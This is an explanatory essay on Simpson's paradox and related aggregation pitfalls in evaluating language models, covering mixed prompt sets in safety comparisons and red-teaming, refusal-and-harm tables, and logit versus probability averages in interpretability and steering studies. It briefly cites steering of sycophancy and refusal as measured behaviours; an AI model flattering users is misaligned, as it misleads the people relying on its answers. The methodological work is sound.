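*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) defines the paradox as an association between two variables that changes sign in every group when the data are split by a third variable. It is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951, though Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described similar effects around 1900. In Simpson's medical example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. But the treated patients recover more often among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). In this example, the association disappears in the whole population but doesn't change sign.

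An association can also appear in the whole population when the groups have none. Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025) construct a table of seven records with this pattern in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*. In an equivalent evaluation, two models fail every hard prompt and pass every easy one. If one model is given four prompts, two of them hard, and the other is given three, two of them hard, their failure rates are 50% and 67%.

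*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes a reversal in Canadian data from the 1970s. French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking families both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97), but fewer in the country as a whole (1.85 against 1.95). This happened because families in Quebec were smaller in both language groups, and 85.3% of French-speaking families lived there, compared with 6.1% of English-speaking ones. The same reversal can occur in any average, including average benchmark scores, as well as in rates.

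### Why identical prompts rule it out

Let aᵥ and bᵥ be the failure rates of models A and B on prompts of kind v, and let wᵥ be that kind's share of the prompts. If both models face the same mix, the difference between their overall failure rates is

Σ wᵥbᵥ − Σ wᵥaᵥ = Σ wᵥ(bᵥ − aᵥ).

If B fails less often on every kind of prompt, every difference in brackets is negative. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so at least one weight is positive. The sum is therefore negative, and B also has the lower overall failure rate.

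If B faces a different mix, with shares uᵥ, the difference has an extra term:

Σ uᵥbᵥ − Σ wᵥaᵥ = Σ wᵥ(bᵥ − aᵥ) + Σ (uᵥ − wᵥ)bᵥ.

The first sum compares the models on A's mix of prompts. The extra term is the change in B's overall rate when its prompts change from A's mix to B's own, and it does not depend on how A performs. In the example, the two terms are −2.8 and +37.6 points, which add up to the observed 34.8.

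Pearl gives a more general version, which he calls a "sure-thing" theorem. An action that makes an event more likely in every subpopulation must make it more likely in the whole population, as long as the action doesn't change the subpopulations' relative sizes. Some interventions discussed below do change them, so the theorem doesn't apply to those interventions.

The result holds for every effect measure discussed so far, because a risk ratio or an odds ratio is above 1 exactly when the risk difference is above 0. Simpson's paradox therefore differs from non-collapsibility, which can occur even when the mix of prompts is the same with and without the jailbreak prefix. In that case, the prefix's overall odds ratio was closer to 1 than the odds ratio in each family, but it could not have fallen below 1.

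All this assumes that the same model is safer in every group. If B is safer on direct requests but less safe on adversarial ones, its overall rank when the models are tested on the same mix depends on the proportion of each kind. This isn't paradoxical, although people often call it Simpson's paradox.

A reversal is also impossible, whatever the two mixes, if one model's highest failure rate is below the other's lowest. If B had failed on only 4% of adversarial requests, it could not have looked worse than A, which fails on 5% of even the direct ones. When the two models' ranges of rates overlap, some group sizes will always produce a reversal.

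The encyclopedia cites simulations in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables contained a reversal by chance. But evaluators can split results by topic, language, prompt length, attack type and many other attributes, and with enough splits a reversal somewhere becomes much more likely. Several apparent reversals may also be the same one. Yang and colleagues searched real datasets systematically and found that between 20.3% and 47.8% of the reversals were redundant, meaning that another reversal described the same pattern under a different label. For example, if every adversarial prompt in a test set is also long, a split by length will show the same reversal as a split by attack type and adds no evidence.

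### How models come to face different prompts

On a fixed benchmark every model gets the same questions, so the proof applies. Many safety comparisons use data from other sources.

Users who choose their own prompts also choose which model to send them to. Someone may send difficult tasks to the most capable model and simple questions to a cheaper one, which lowers the capable model's success rate. Even test sets with similar purposes can differ in content. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic (2025)* sorted the questions in popular evaluations by subject and found that humanities and social science made up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena, where users submit their own prompts, but more than half of MMLU, which is in English. In MMLU's Korean counterpart, 76.1% of the questions are about science and technology. A model could therefore do better in Korean than in English on every subject and still have a lower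 overall score in Korean.

Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, produces unequal mixes of prompts when the testers adapt to each model. A team that finds direct requests useless against one model will move on to elaborate attacks. If it moves on sooner than it did with another model, the two success rates are measured on different mixes of attacks. The number of attempts per prompt may also differ, which is a separate problem.

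Evaluators can also create an imbalance by discarding unfinished runs. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 easy and 100 hard tasks. One solves 90 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, or 65% overall. The other is slower, and 80 of its hard runs exceed the time limit. It solves 85 easy tasks and 7 of the 20 hard ones it finishes. If the evaluator drops the unfinished runs, the slower agent scores 77%, although it does worse on easy tasks (85% against 90%) and on the hard tasks it finishes (35% against 40%). If unfinished runs count as failures, it scores 46%.

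Logs from deployed systems often have several of these problems at once, since two products rarely have the same users and the users of one product change over time. In early Covid-19 data, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the overall death rate among cases was higher in Italy than in China, but the rate in every age group was lower in Italy. A company that compares incident rates before and after an update is in a similar position if the update attracted new kinds of users.

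### Which table to trust

After finding a reversal, an analyst has to decide whether to believe the overall figures or the split ones. The numbers alone aren't enough to decide, because the right choice depends on what caused what. Pearl credits Lindley and Novick with showing in 1981 that, for the same data, the overall table can be the right one to use in one context and the split table in another.

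Pearl's method is to draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. If the question is how the choice of model affects the chance of failure, the paths that follow the arrows from the choice to the failure carry that effect. A path that starts with an arrow pointing into the choice carries a spurious association, because it runs through something that influenced which model got the request. According to Pearl's back-door criterion, one should split by a variable if it blocks all the spurious paths and is not a consequence of the choice.

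In the two-model example, the kind of request affected both which model received it and how likely the model was to fail, and neither model affected the kind of request. The split table is therefore the right one, and model B is safer, as long as nothing else influenced both the choice of model and the outcome. If B's adversarial requests also came from more skilled attackers, neither table would give the correct effect.

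Simpson gave two examples in 1951. He thought the sensible answer was in the split table for the medical example and in the combined table for the example about a pack of cards. Pearl cites Hernán, Clayton and Keiding (2011) for the causal difference between them. In the medical example, the patient's sex is a common cause of treatment and recovery, while in the card example, the variable that splits the data is a common effect of the two variables being compared.

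Splitting by a common effect can create an association where none exists, even if the variable is recorded before either model answers. Suppose a company gives model B to business customers and model A to everyone else. Its software flags an incoming conversation if it comes from a business account or looks difficult. Half the conversations with each model are difficult, and both models fail on half of the difficult ones and none of the easy ones, so each fails 25% of the time. Among flagged conversations, model A fails 50% of the time, because conversations from ordinary customers are flagged only if they are difficult. Model B still fails 25% of the time, because all business conversations are flagged. An analyst who split the logs by every variable recorded in advance, including the flag, would conclude that B is twice as safet as A, although the two are equally safe.

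Adding more variables doesn't necessarily bring the analyst closer to the truth either. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get better grades overall, worse grades within every age group, and better grades within every combination of age and parental income. He draws a diagram in which each new variable can reverse the result and the correct answer comes alternately from the split and the combined data.

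Evaluators can avoid confounding more easily than most social scientists can. If they run both models on every prompt, nothing about a prompt can influence which model receives it, so there are no spurious paths to block. The overall comparison is then correct for that set of prompts, and no causal diagram is needed. Randomly assigning prompts to models does the same on average, though small samples may still be somewhat unbalanced.

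Some questions are descriptive rather than causal. A regulator who wants to know how often model B complied with the forbidden requests it received should use the observed rate, 45.3%. But that rate doesn't show that switching those users to model A would have reduced compliance.

### When splitting is the mistake

Splitting results by something the intervention changes can reverse an effect even when both conditions use identical prompts. Suppose researchers run a model on the same 1,000 harmful prompts before and after extra safety training, score each answer for harm, and note whether the model refused. As in the guardrail study described earlier, some refusals are also harmful.

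| Answers | Harmful before training | Harmful after training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10 of 500 (2%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| Other answers | 200 of 500 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| All | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 96 of 1,000 (9.6%) |

Harm becomes more common both among refusals and among the other answers, but it falls by more than half overall. This is a Simpson reversal, and here the overall table gives the right conclusion. The no-reversal proof doesn't apply because the training moved 400 prompts from one group to the other, which changed the group sizes.

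Both rates can rise even if no prompt gets a worse response than before. Suppose that, of the 400 prompts the model starts refusing, 140 received harmful answers before training and 260 received harmless ones. After training, 26 of the 140 get refusals that still contain something harmful, and the other 114 get harmless refusals. The 26 raise the harmful rate among refusals from 2% to 4%. The 100 prompts that the model still answers get the same answers as before, 60 harmful and 40 harmless. The rate among non-refusals rises only because training removed a larger proportion of the harmless answers than of the harmful ones.

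An evaluator who scores harm only on the prompts the model answers would report an increase from 40% to 60% and conclude that the training had backfired. These rates show how often an answer is harmful when the user gets one, but the difference between them isn't the effect of the training on harm, because it compares 500 prompts with a selected 100 of them. Comparing the two versions on the prompts that both answer shows how the training changed the content of answers. Here the harm rate is 60% for both, so the content didn't change. Researchers need repeated runs to tell which prompts both versions usually answer.

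Pearl makes the same point with a drug that helps patients partly by lowering their blood pressure. Comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same blood pressure after treatment leaves out that part of the benefit. In evaluations, splitting results by answer length, by whether an agent used a tool or by whether the scoring software could read the answer can cause the same problem if the intervention changes the feature used for the split.

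Pearl considers the paradox resolved, but Dong, Cai and Zhao object in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that confounding cannot explain every case. The refusal table gives this objection some support, because both versions of the model received the same prompts and so nothing confounded the overall comparison. The causal method still identifies the correct table here, because the back-door criterion forbids splitting the data by a consequence of the intervention.

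### Reversals and dependence on weights

Three recent studies of language models warn that aggregate scores can mislead. One invokes Simpson's paradox, but none reports a true reversal.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, tested whether training a model to be less biased about gender makes it more biased about other things. They used BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half of its questions are ambiguous. In one of these, a couple considers a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model has to say who is good at the job. The right answer is that this can't be determined. The other half add details that determine the answer. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,847 of the gender questions with Direct Preference Optimization, a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over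 another. They compared accuracy before and after training.

Overall accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. But on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell by 11.0 points for Mistral, 14.3 for Llama and 2.4 for Qwen.

| Llama 3.1 8B, physical appearance | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 57.60% | 43.26% | −14.34 |
| Questions with a definite answer | 67.95% | 88.20% | +20.25 |
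| All | 62.76% | 65.74% | +2.98 |

Paraschou and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, but accuracy falls on the ambiguous questions and rises on the others, and the overall change lies between the two. A Simpson reversal would require accuracy to fall in both halves and rise overall, which is impossible when the model answers the same questions before and after. The overall change is positive because half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous. If more than about 59% were, it would be negative.

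A developer who looked only at the overall figure would miss a large loss of accuracy on questions where the model should admit that it doesn't know. However, accuracy counts any definite answer to an ambiguous question as an error, whether it follows the stereotype or contradicts it, so the loss shows that the models guess more often, but not necessarily that their guesses are more prejudiced.

The Mistral results also contain a small shift in mix caused by dropped answers. Before training, the model often failed to follow the required format, and only 1,471 of its 1,576 answers on physical appearance were valid. The reported accuracies match a calculation that leaves out the invalid answers. More of the invalid answers were on questions with a definite answer, so ambiguous questions made up 51.5% of the valid answers before training and 50.0% afterwards. With equal weights before and after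 training, the overall gain would be 7.1 points instead of the reported 6.5. Counting invalid answers as errors has a much larger effect, raising the gain to 11.0 points and reducing the loss on ambiguous questions from 11.0 points to about 7.6. Training affects whether an answer is valid, so including every question gives the fairer estimate of its effect on correct answers.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions, each labelled by subject, skill and cultural focus. The researchers ran 15 open-weight models on 32,954 of its English questions. In 31 of the 105 possible pairs of models (29.5%), the model that did better on science did worse on art and sports. Every model answered the same questions, so this is again a case of results differing between groups. Which model in such a pair is better overall depends on how much weight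 each subject gets. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since closely matched models can easily change places. The classifier that assigned subjects was also right only 87% of the time.

To see how much the weights matter, the researchers repeatedly drew test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, evenly by subject, and with the subject mixes of Chatbot Arena and of another benchmark, MixEval. A model's average accuracy varied between the four methods by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 points in Korean, more than many gaps between neighbouring models. Among pairs of models whose overall scores were within 5 points, the median gap was 1.2 points, but their accuracies on individual subjects differed by a median of 4.7. The mix also changed which model to recommend. Qwen3-Next-80B ranked first on a general set balanced by subject, but the smaller Qwen3-30B ranked first on questions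 chosen for a legal chatbot.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a number that would warn readers when an average depends heavily on its weights. They divide a benchmark into k subdomains by grouping questions on which a model gives similar probabilities to the possible answers. If subdomain i has a share wᵢ of the questions and the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, its closeness to the overall accuracy μ is

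Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²),

where b is a scale based on how much the accuracies vary. They multiply each closeness by the subdomain's share and rescale the results to sum to one, giving pᵢ. The measure, called HARMONY, is the entropy of these values divided by its maximum:

H = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln k.

The measure runs from 0, when a single subdomain dominates, to 1, when all the pᵢ are equal. The researchers calculated it for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and then removed questions that were too similar to others. Accuracy changed significantly on benchmarks with low values, such as the biomedical test PubMedQA, but hardly changed on those with high values, such as the reading test BoolQ. This too is evidence that scores depend on weights. The analysis couldn't reveal a Simpson reversal between two models, because each model has its own subdomains, so there are no common groups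 to compare them in.

The contrast between the benchmarks comes partly from the study's design. Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed up to half of the questions when HARMONY was low but only 5% when it was highest, and removing more questions naturally moves a score more. They report a separate check on the pruning rate.

The formula can also give odd results. If a model is equally accurate on two subdomains that contain 90% and 10% of the questions, HARMONY is only 0.47, although the average equals the accuracy on both. If the subdomains are equally large, their accuracies are equally far from the average, so HARMONY is 1 however much they differ. For example, Llama's accuracies after training are 43% and 88% on the two halves of BBQ's questions on physical appearance, and HARMONY would be 1.

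## Averaging logits and averaging probabilities

Even with a fixed set of prompts and fixed weights, the sign of an average effect can depend on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. Evaluators usually average how often an outcome occurs, whereas interpretability researchers usually average logit differences. For example, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures a vector's effect on a prompt by the change in logit difference, and uses the mean logit difference at seven steering strengths to rate how well a behaviour can be steered. Such averages are mathematically valid, but people often read them as descriptions of what the model does.

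### Three summaries

Let p₀ᵢ be the probability of an outcome on prompt i without a change, p₁ᵢ the probability with the change, and L(p) the log-odds of p. For n equally weighted prompts, a researcher can report any of three summaries.

| Summary | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean log-odds change | (1/n) Σ [L(p₁ᵢ) − L(p₀ᵢ)] |
| Mean probability change | (1/n) Σ (p₁ᵢ − p₀ᵢ) |
| Marginal log-odds ratio | L(average of p₁ᵢ) − L(average of p₀ᵢ) |

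The marginal log-odds ratio is the logarithm of the non-collapsible odds ratio discussed earlier, so it can fall outside the range of the per-prompt effects. The mean log-odds change always lies within that range because it is a linear average. If every prompt gains 2 units of log-odds, the mean is 2, whatever the baselines. But the mean log-odds change doesn't measure how much more often the outcome occurs.

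The mean probability change and the marginal log-odds ratio always have the same sign, because log-odds increase with probability. The mean log-odds change can have the opposite sign, as in this two-prompt example.

| | Probability before | Probability after | Log-odds change | Probability change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.000001 | 0.000055 | +4 | +0.0001 |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 0.269 | −1 | −0.2311 |
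| Average | 0.25 | 0.134 | +1.5 | −0.1155 |

The marginal log-odds ratio is −0.76, and if the outcome is a harmful answer, the change nearly halves the rate of harm. Yet the mean log-odds change is +1.5, which means that the geometric mean of the odds, the quantity used in Coston and Kennedy's proposal, rises from 0.001 to 0.0045.

The two averages weight the prompts differently. If the log-odds on prompt i change by δᵢ, the probability changes by kᵢδᵢ, where kᵢ is a positive number that depends on where the prompt starts and ends. For small changes, kᵢ is about p(1−p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and almost zero at one in a million. The mean probability change is therefore

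(1/n) Σ kᵢδᵢ,

and the mean log-odds change is the same sum with every kᵢ replaced by 1. In the example, k is 0.0000134 for the first prompt and 0.231 for the second, so the second counts about 17,000 times as much in the average probability.

The two averages have opposite signs across a wide range of mixes of the two kinds of prompt. The mean log-odds change is positive if the first kind makes up more than 20% of the target mix. The mean probability change is negative unless the first kind outnumbers the second by more than about 4,300 to 1.

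Averages of log-odds also depend on how researchers treat extreme probabilities. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so anyone who estimates probabilities from a limited number of runs, or asks people for them, needs a rule for those cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard to check, raised probabilities below 1% to 1% and lowered those above 99% to 99% before taking log-odds. Under that rule, the first prompt in the example would show no change, and the mean log-odds change would be −0.5 instead of +1.5. The study reported both accuracy and log-odds and found no significant overall difference between its two groups on either.

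### The case for logit differences

Logit differences suit interpretability researchers who want to know how much each part of a network contributes to an answer. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each attention head and feed-forward block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. At the end, the model normalises the total and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Matrix multiplication is linear, so the difference between two tokens' logits is a sum of contributions, one from each component. The normalisation complicates this slightly because it rescales every contribution by a factor that depends on the total.

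Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In the sentence about John and Mary, it adds 1 to the logit difference in Mary's favour regardless of what the other components do. Its effect on Mary's probability depends heavily on the other components, because they determine the logit difference before it adds 1.

A logit difference also removes effects that the researcher isn't studying. If a head raises the logits of all names equally, it makes "Mary" more probable but doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John, and the difference between their logits stays the same.

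The 2023 study *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* provides the best-known evidence for preferring logit differences. Earlier research on the small model GPT-2 had found two attention heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that push the model away from the right name. To see whether patching would find them, the researchers altered each sentence so that the model no longer favoured that name, then restored one head's original output at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean.

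In the altered sentences, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The cut-off for detection was a reduction of 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, so the probability measure missed it, although the logit difference revealed both heads. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones reduced the baseline to 0.0005, and the probability measure then missed both. This failure follows from arithmetic and would occur in a model of any size, even though the study is old and its models are small.

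Recent papers still choose logit differences for similar reasons. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, compared several measures and rejected probabilities partly because they squeezed the results into a narrow range. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, steered a model's judgments about whether actions are acceptable. On 59% of the test items, the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1, and Shi argues that changes in probability would be negligible there. Whether they would be depends on how far below 0.1 the items start. On items where "acceptable" was the right answer, steering raised the logit difference by 2.24 on average. If the two answers share all the probability, a shift of that size raises a probability of 0.001 to only 0.009, but raises one of 0.05 to 0.33.

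### The case for probabilities

Users receive sampled answers, so the amount of harm depends on probabilities. In a million runs of each prompt in the example, the change would add about 54 harmful answers on the first prompt and remove about 231,000 on the second. Whichever scale is used for averaging, the change would reduce harm overall unless a harmful answer to the first prompt is thousands of times worse than one to the second.

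Adding probabilities also gives the correct total when an outcome can take several forms. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) study whether a model follows "The book on the table" with a singular verb. Their main measure is the total probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. They describe the common alternative as the sum of the logits of all singular verbs minus the sum for plural verbs, which gives a verb the model would almost never use the same weight as "is".

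When several words are acceptable, their average log-probability and average probability can move in opposite directions, even on a single prompt. Suppose a researcher measures cheerfulness by the average log-probability of "glad" and "thrilled", which start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.000001. If the first log-probability falls by 1 and the second rises by 4, the average rises by 1.5, but the chance that the model produces either word falls from 0.50 to 0.18. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* tested a version of its measure that kept only the highest-scoring words, in case irrelevant words diluted the signal, but settled on the average over the full set. Shi avoids the problem by adding the probabilities of "acceptable", "yes" and their capitalised forms before taking the logarithm.

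A difference between two probabilities always lies between −1 and 1, whereas a logit difference has no limit. The fixed range prevents one prompt with an enormous logit change from dominating the average probability difference.

A logit difference can also rise because the model has got worse. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch which damages the network indiscriminately will make its output more uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's probability if it was high. Suppose "John" has probability 0.6 and the right answer, "Mary", has 0.01. If the damage reduces both to 0.001, the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" rises by 4.1, even though "Mary" is now ten times less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately.

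Some authors state the limits of their measure. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) fixes two tokens before each intervention and tests predictions of how their logit difference will change. It describes this as a diagnostic and doesn't treat it as a measure of accuracy or the quality of generated text. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models compare numbers, normalises the change in logit difference. Where patching almost never produces the target answer, the paper explains that the score shows how far the logit difference moved, not that the answer changed.

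An average probability isn't necessarily a rate of behaviour either. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal. Raj converted the logits of two answer options on each question into probabilities that sum to one, then averaged these over the questions. This calculation ignores how often the model would say something else. The effects carried over closely to new questions in the same format, with a rank correlation of 0.945, but unevenly to free writing, which Raj tested for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Estimating how often a deployed model misbehaves requires scoring the text it writes.

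### Using both measures

Researchers can use logits and probabilities to answer different questions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) investigates why language models miscount the letters in words. It uses logit differences to trace where in the network a preference for the correct count builds up, and a probability gap to measure how much the model's actual answer displaces the correct one.

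Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, applied a stricter standard, requiring a finding to hold on both scales. They asked models that process speech to judge whether a speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired, then disabled small sets of neurons chosen because they fired more often for one group than the other. They compared the effect of disabling each of 24 sets with that of disabling 20 random sets of the same size and distribution across layers. A set counted only if it stood out from the random sets in both the change in average probability and the average change in log-odds.

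Seven of the 24 sets passed. The four with the largest effects moved the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6 per recording, compared with at most 0.17 on average for the random sets. The scales agreed well in this experiment, with the same nine sets exceeding all their random counterparts on both. But one of the seven was less robust in probability when the researchers resampled the recordings, exceeding all its random counterparts in 77% of samples, compared with 91% on the log-odds scale. Requiring an effect on both scales guards against counting a large logit shift that barely affects the output, or a shift in average probability that comes from a few borderline recordings.

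*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) intervened on neurons in a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The average logit difference was 1.612, compared with 0.723 in a control condition. The corresponding figures were 0.057 and 0.031 for probability, and 0.0059 and 0.0030 for accuracy. The intervention had about twice the effect of the control on all three scales, but a reader who saw only the logits would not know that accuracy changed by just over half a percentage point.

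A small change in logits can show that a model's behaviour has changed little. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) considers whether a model behaves the same after a switch to different software or a less precise number format. Logits are the easiest thing to compare, so the paper derives limits on how much a given logit change can alter the model's output. One simple limit of this kind comes from the logistic curve, whose slope is never more than one quarter, so a change of δ in log-odds moves a probability by at most δ/4. If the average absolute change in log-odds on a set of prompts is 0.1, the average probability cannot change by more than 2.5 percentage points. The changes must be absolute because large changes in opposite directions can average to zero.

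### Pass/fail scoring

Many evaluations reduce each answer to a pass or a fail. If the model samples its answers and the evaluator runs each prompt many times, the pass rate estimates the probability of a pass, so averaging passes and fails introduces no bias. But researchers often run each prompt once and have the model always choose its most probable token. An answer then changes only when a different token becomes the most probable, so other changes in probability don't affect the score.

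In a second test, Shi used ten questions framed around consequences and ten framed around rules. Steering raised the logit difference on the consequence questions by 2.61 on average without changing any answers. It produced a similar shift on the rule questions and changed three answers from wrong to right. Shi takes this as evidence that the steering direction acts differently on the two kinds of question, but also says the result is consistent with a ceiling effect. Since the shifts were similar, the answers may have started at different distances from the threshold. The sample is also small, and if steering were equally likely to change an answer of either kind, all three changes would fall in the same group about one time in five.

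Thresholds cause particular trouble when researchers test one component at a time. Suppose the wrong answer leads by 3 logits and three components can each add 1.2 in favour of the right one. Restoring any one of them leaves the answer wrong, so all three look irrelevant. Restoring them in sequence corrects the answer only at the third, which then seems responsible for the whole change. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for exploring a network. They consider accuracy reasonable for confirming a finished hypothesis, since getting the question right is often what matters.

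A threshold can enlarge a contrast as well as hide one. In the Othello experiment, a legal move is hard to push out of the model's top choices because the model spreads its probability evenly over all legal moves. The researchers therefore also counted how often the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value. By this count, the intervention had four to ten times the effect of the control, depending on the comparison, while the average effects differed by a factor of about two. The intervention and control differed most in how often they produced very large reductions, which a mean combines with all the small ones.

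*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) counts steering as effective on a prompt if the logit difference moves at least 0.2 in the intended direction. With two possible answers, a shift of 0.2 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.55 and one of 0.01 to 0.012. The paper acknowledges that nobody has established how large a shift must be to change behaviour meaningfully. The required shift varies between prompts because it depends on the starting probability.

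### When the summaries agree

All three summaries have the same sign if every prompt moves in the same direction. In the formula for the mean probability change, every kᵢ is positive, so if no δᵢ is negative and at least one is positive, both sums are positive. The marginal log-odds ratio is then positive too, because it always has the same sign as the mean probability change.

The condition isn't necessary, since the two averages often agree in sign even when some prompts increase and others decrease. But no condition on the baselines alone guarantees agreement. Even if three prompts all start at a probability of 0.5, a gain of 3 logits on one and a loss of 1 logit on each of the others gives a mean log-odds change of +0.33 and a mean probability change of −0.003.

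The guarantee depends on the direction in which the outcome's own log-odds move. A logit difference between two tokens can rise on every prompt while the probability of the favoured token falls on every prompt, as happened with the damaged network that became less likely to output either name. For a logit difference, the guarantee therefore applies only to probabilities calculated from those two tokens alone, as in Raj's experiment.

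Uniform movement is rare enough that researchers should check for it. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared pairs of prompts that differed only in emotional content, such as an acceptance to a PhD programme and a neutral email about it. The score was the average log-probability of ten cheerful words, including "congratulations" and "glad", minus that of six flat or apologetic ones. With Llama 3.2 1B, good news raised the score by 2.66 on average, but only 79 of the 100 pairs moved in the expected direction. The most consistent result was for Qwen2.5 3B with bad news, where the average change was −9.45 and 95 pairs moved as expected. Venkatesh reports these percentages next to the means, so readers can see that movement was not uniform in any case.

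## Averages that hide opposite effects

When a change improves a model's behaviour on some prompts and worsens it on others, the gains and losses partly cancel in the average effect. This cancellation happens on every scale, including logits and probabilities, and even when both conditions use the same prompts.

Suppose a developer tries to make a model more honest, and the average rate of honest answers on a test set rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The rate may have risen from 0.4 to 0.6 on every prompt, a shift of +0.2. Or the model may have gone from never honest to always honest on 60% of the prompts, a shift of +1, and from always honest to never honest on the other 40%, a shift of −1. The average shift is again 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but in this case the developer should apply the change only to the 60%, which would make the model honest on every prompt.

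The share moved the wrong way is the proportion of prompts on which the outcome changes in the opposite direction to the intended one. It is 0% in the uniform case and 40% in the split case. A related number, the cancelled fraction, compares the net effect with the total movement:

1 − |Σ δᵢ| / Σ |δᵢ|,

where δᵢ is the effect on prompt i. It is 0 in the uniform case and 80% in the split case, where the average prompt moves by 1 but only 0.2 of that survives in the mean. Each unit of loss cancels one unit of gain, so the cancelled fraction is twice the losing side's share of the total movement.

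The share of prompts that moved the wrong way is the same in probabilities and log-odds, since both rise or fall together on any one prompt. However, it ignores the size of the losses. If 21% of prompts went from never honest to always honest and the other 79% each lost 0.01, the average would still rise by about 0.2. Few developers would reject that change, even though 79% of prompts moved the wrong way. A useful report therefore also gives the size of the losses.

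### Bounds for patients, estimates for prompts

Medical researchers can rarely measure the share of patients a drug harms. Suppose 40% of patients in a trial recover without a drug and 60% recover with it. A harmed patient is one who would recover without the drug but not with it, so the drug can harm at most 40% of patients. It may harm nobody, if everyone who would recover without it also recovers with it. The trial results are consistent with any share from 0 to 40%.

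If the recovery rates are r₀ without the drug and r₁ with it, the share harmed lies between max(0, r₀ − r₁) and min(r₀, 1 − r₁). A larger trial gives better estimates of r₀ and r₁ but leaves the gap between the bounds. Data on the patients can narrow the gap. For example, if no man recovers without the drug, the drug cannot prevent any man's recovery. In Hernán and Robins's example of the Greek gods, where half die with a transplant and half without, the bounds are 0 and 50%, and the true share harmed is 30%.

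Researchers who study language models don't need such bounds, because they can run a prompt repeatedly in each condition and see which one makes the outcome more likely. If the outcome is a logit difference, one run per condition is enough, because the model computes its logits before any random sampling.

### Noise that looks like harm

When researchers have to sample answers, chance alone makes some prompts look harmed. Suppose the probability is 0.5 on every prompt, with and without the change, and each prompt is run ten times in each condition. On average, the observed rate will be lower with the change on 41% of the prompts, the same on 18% and higher on 41%. A developer who counted the apparent losses would wrongly conclude that the change harms two in five prompts.

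The next table shows what ten runs per condition would give in the uniform case, the split case, and a mixed case. In the mixed case, the rate rises from 0.35 to 0.65 on three quarters of the prompts and falls from 0.55 to 0.45 on the rest. The average rate goes from 0.4 to 0.6 in all three cases.

| Case | True share moved the wrong way | Share that appears to, on ten runs | Variance of observed effects | Sampling variance | Real variance |
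|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0% | 13% | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 |
| Mixed | 25% | 19% | 0.077 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| Split | 40% | 40% | 0.960 | 0 | 0.960 |

Counting apparent losses overstates the harm in the uniform case and understates it in the mixed case, where many of the harmed prompts show a tie or a gain by chance.

The last three columns show one way to separate noise from heterogeneity. The variance of the observed effects is the real variance between prompts plus the average sampling variance. For a prompt with observed rates p̂₀ and p̂₁ from n runs each, an unbiased estimate of the sampling variance is

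[p̂₀(1 − p̂₀) + p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)] / (n − 1).

The researcher averages this over the prompts and subtracts the average from the variance of the observed effects. If little remains, the data provide no evidence that the effect varies.

The remainder measures the spread of the effects but not how many are negative. In the mixed case, the effects have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If they followed a normal distribution, 12% would be negative, but the true share is 25%. To estimate that share, a researcher needs either more runs or a good guess at the shape of the distribution. With a hundred runs per condition, fewer than 1% of prompts in the uniform case would look harmed.

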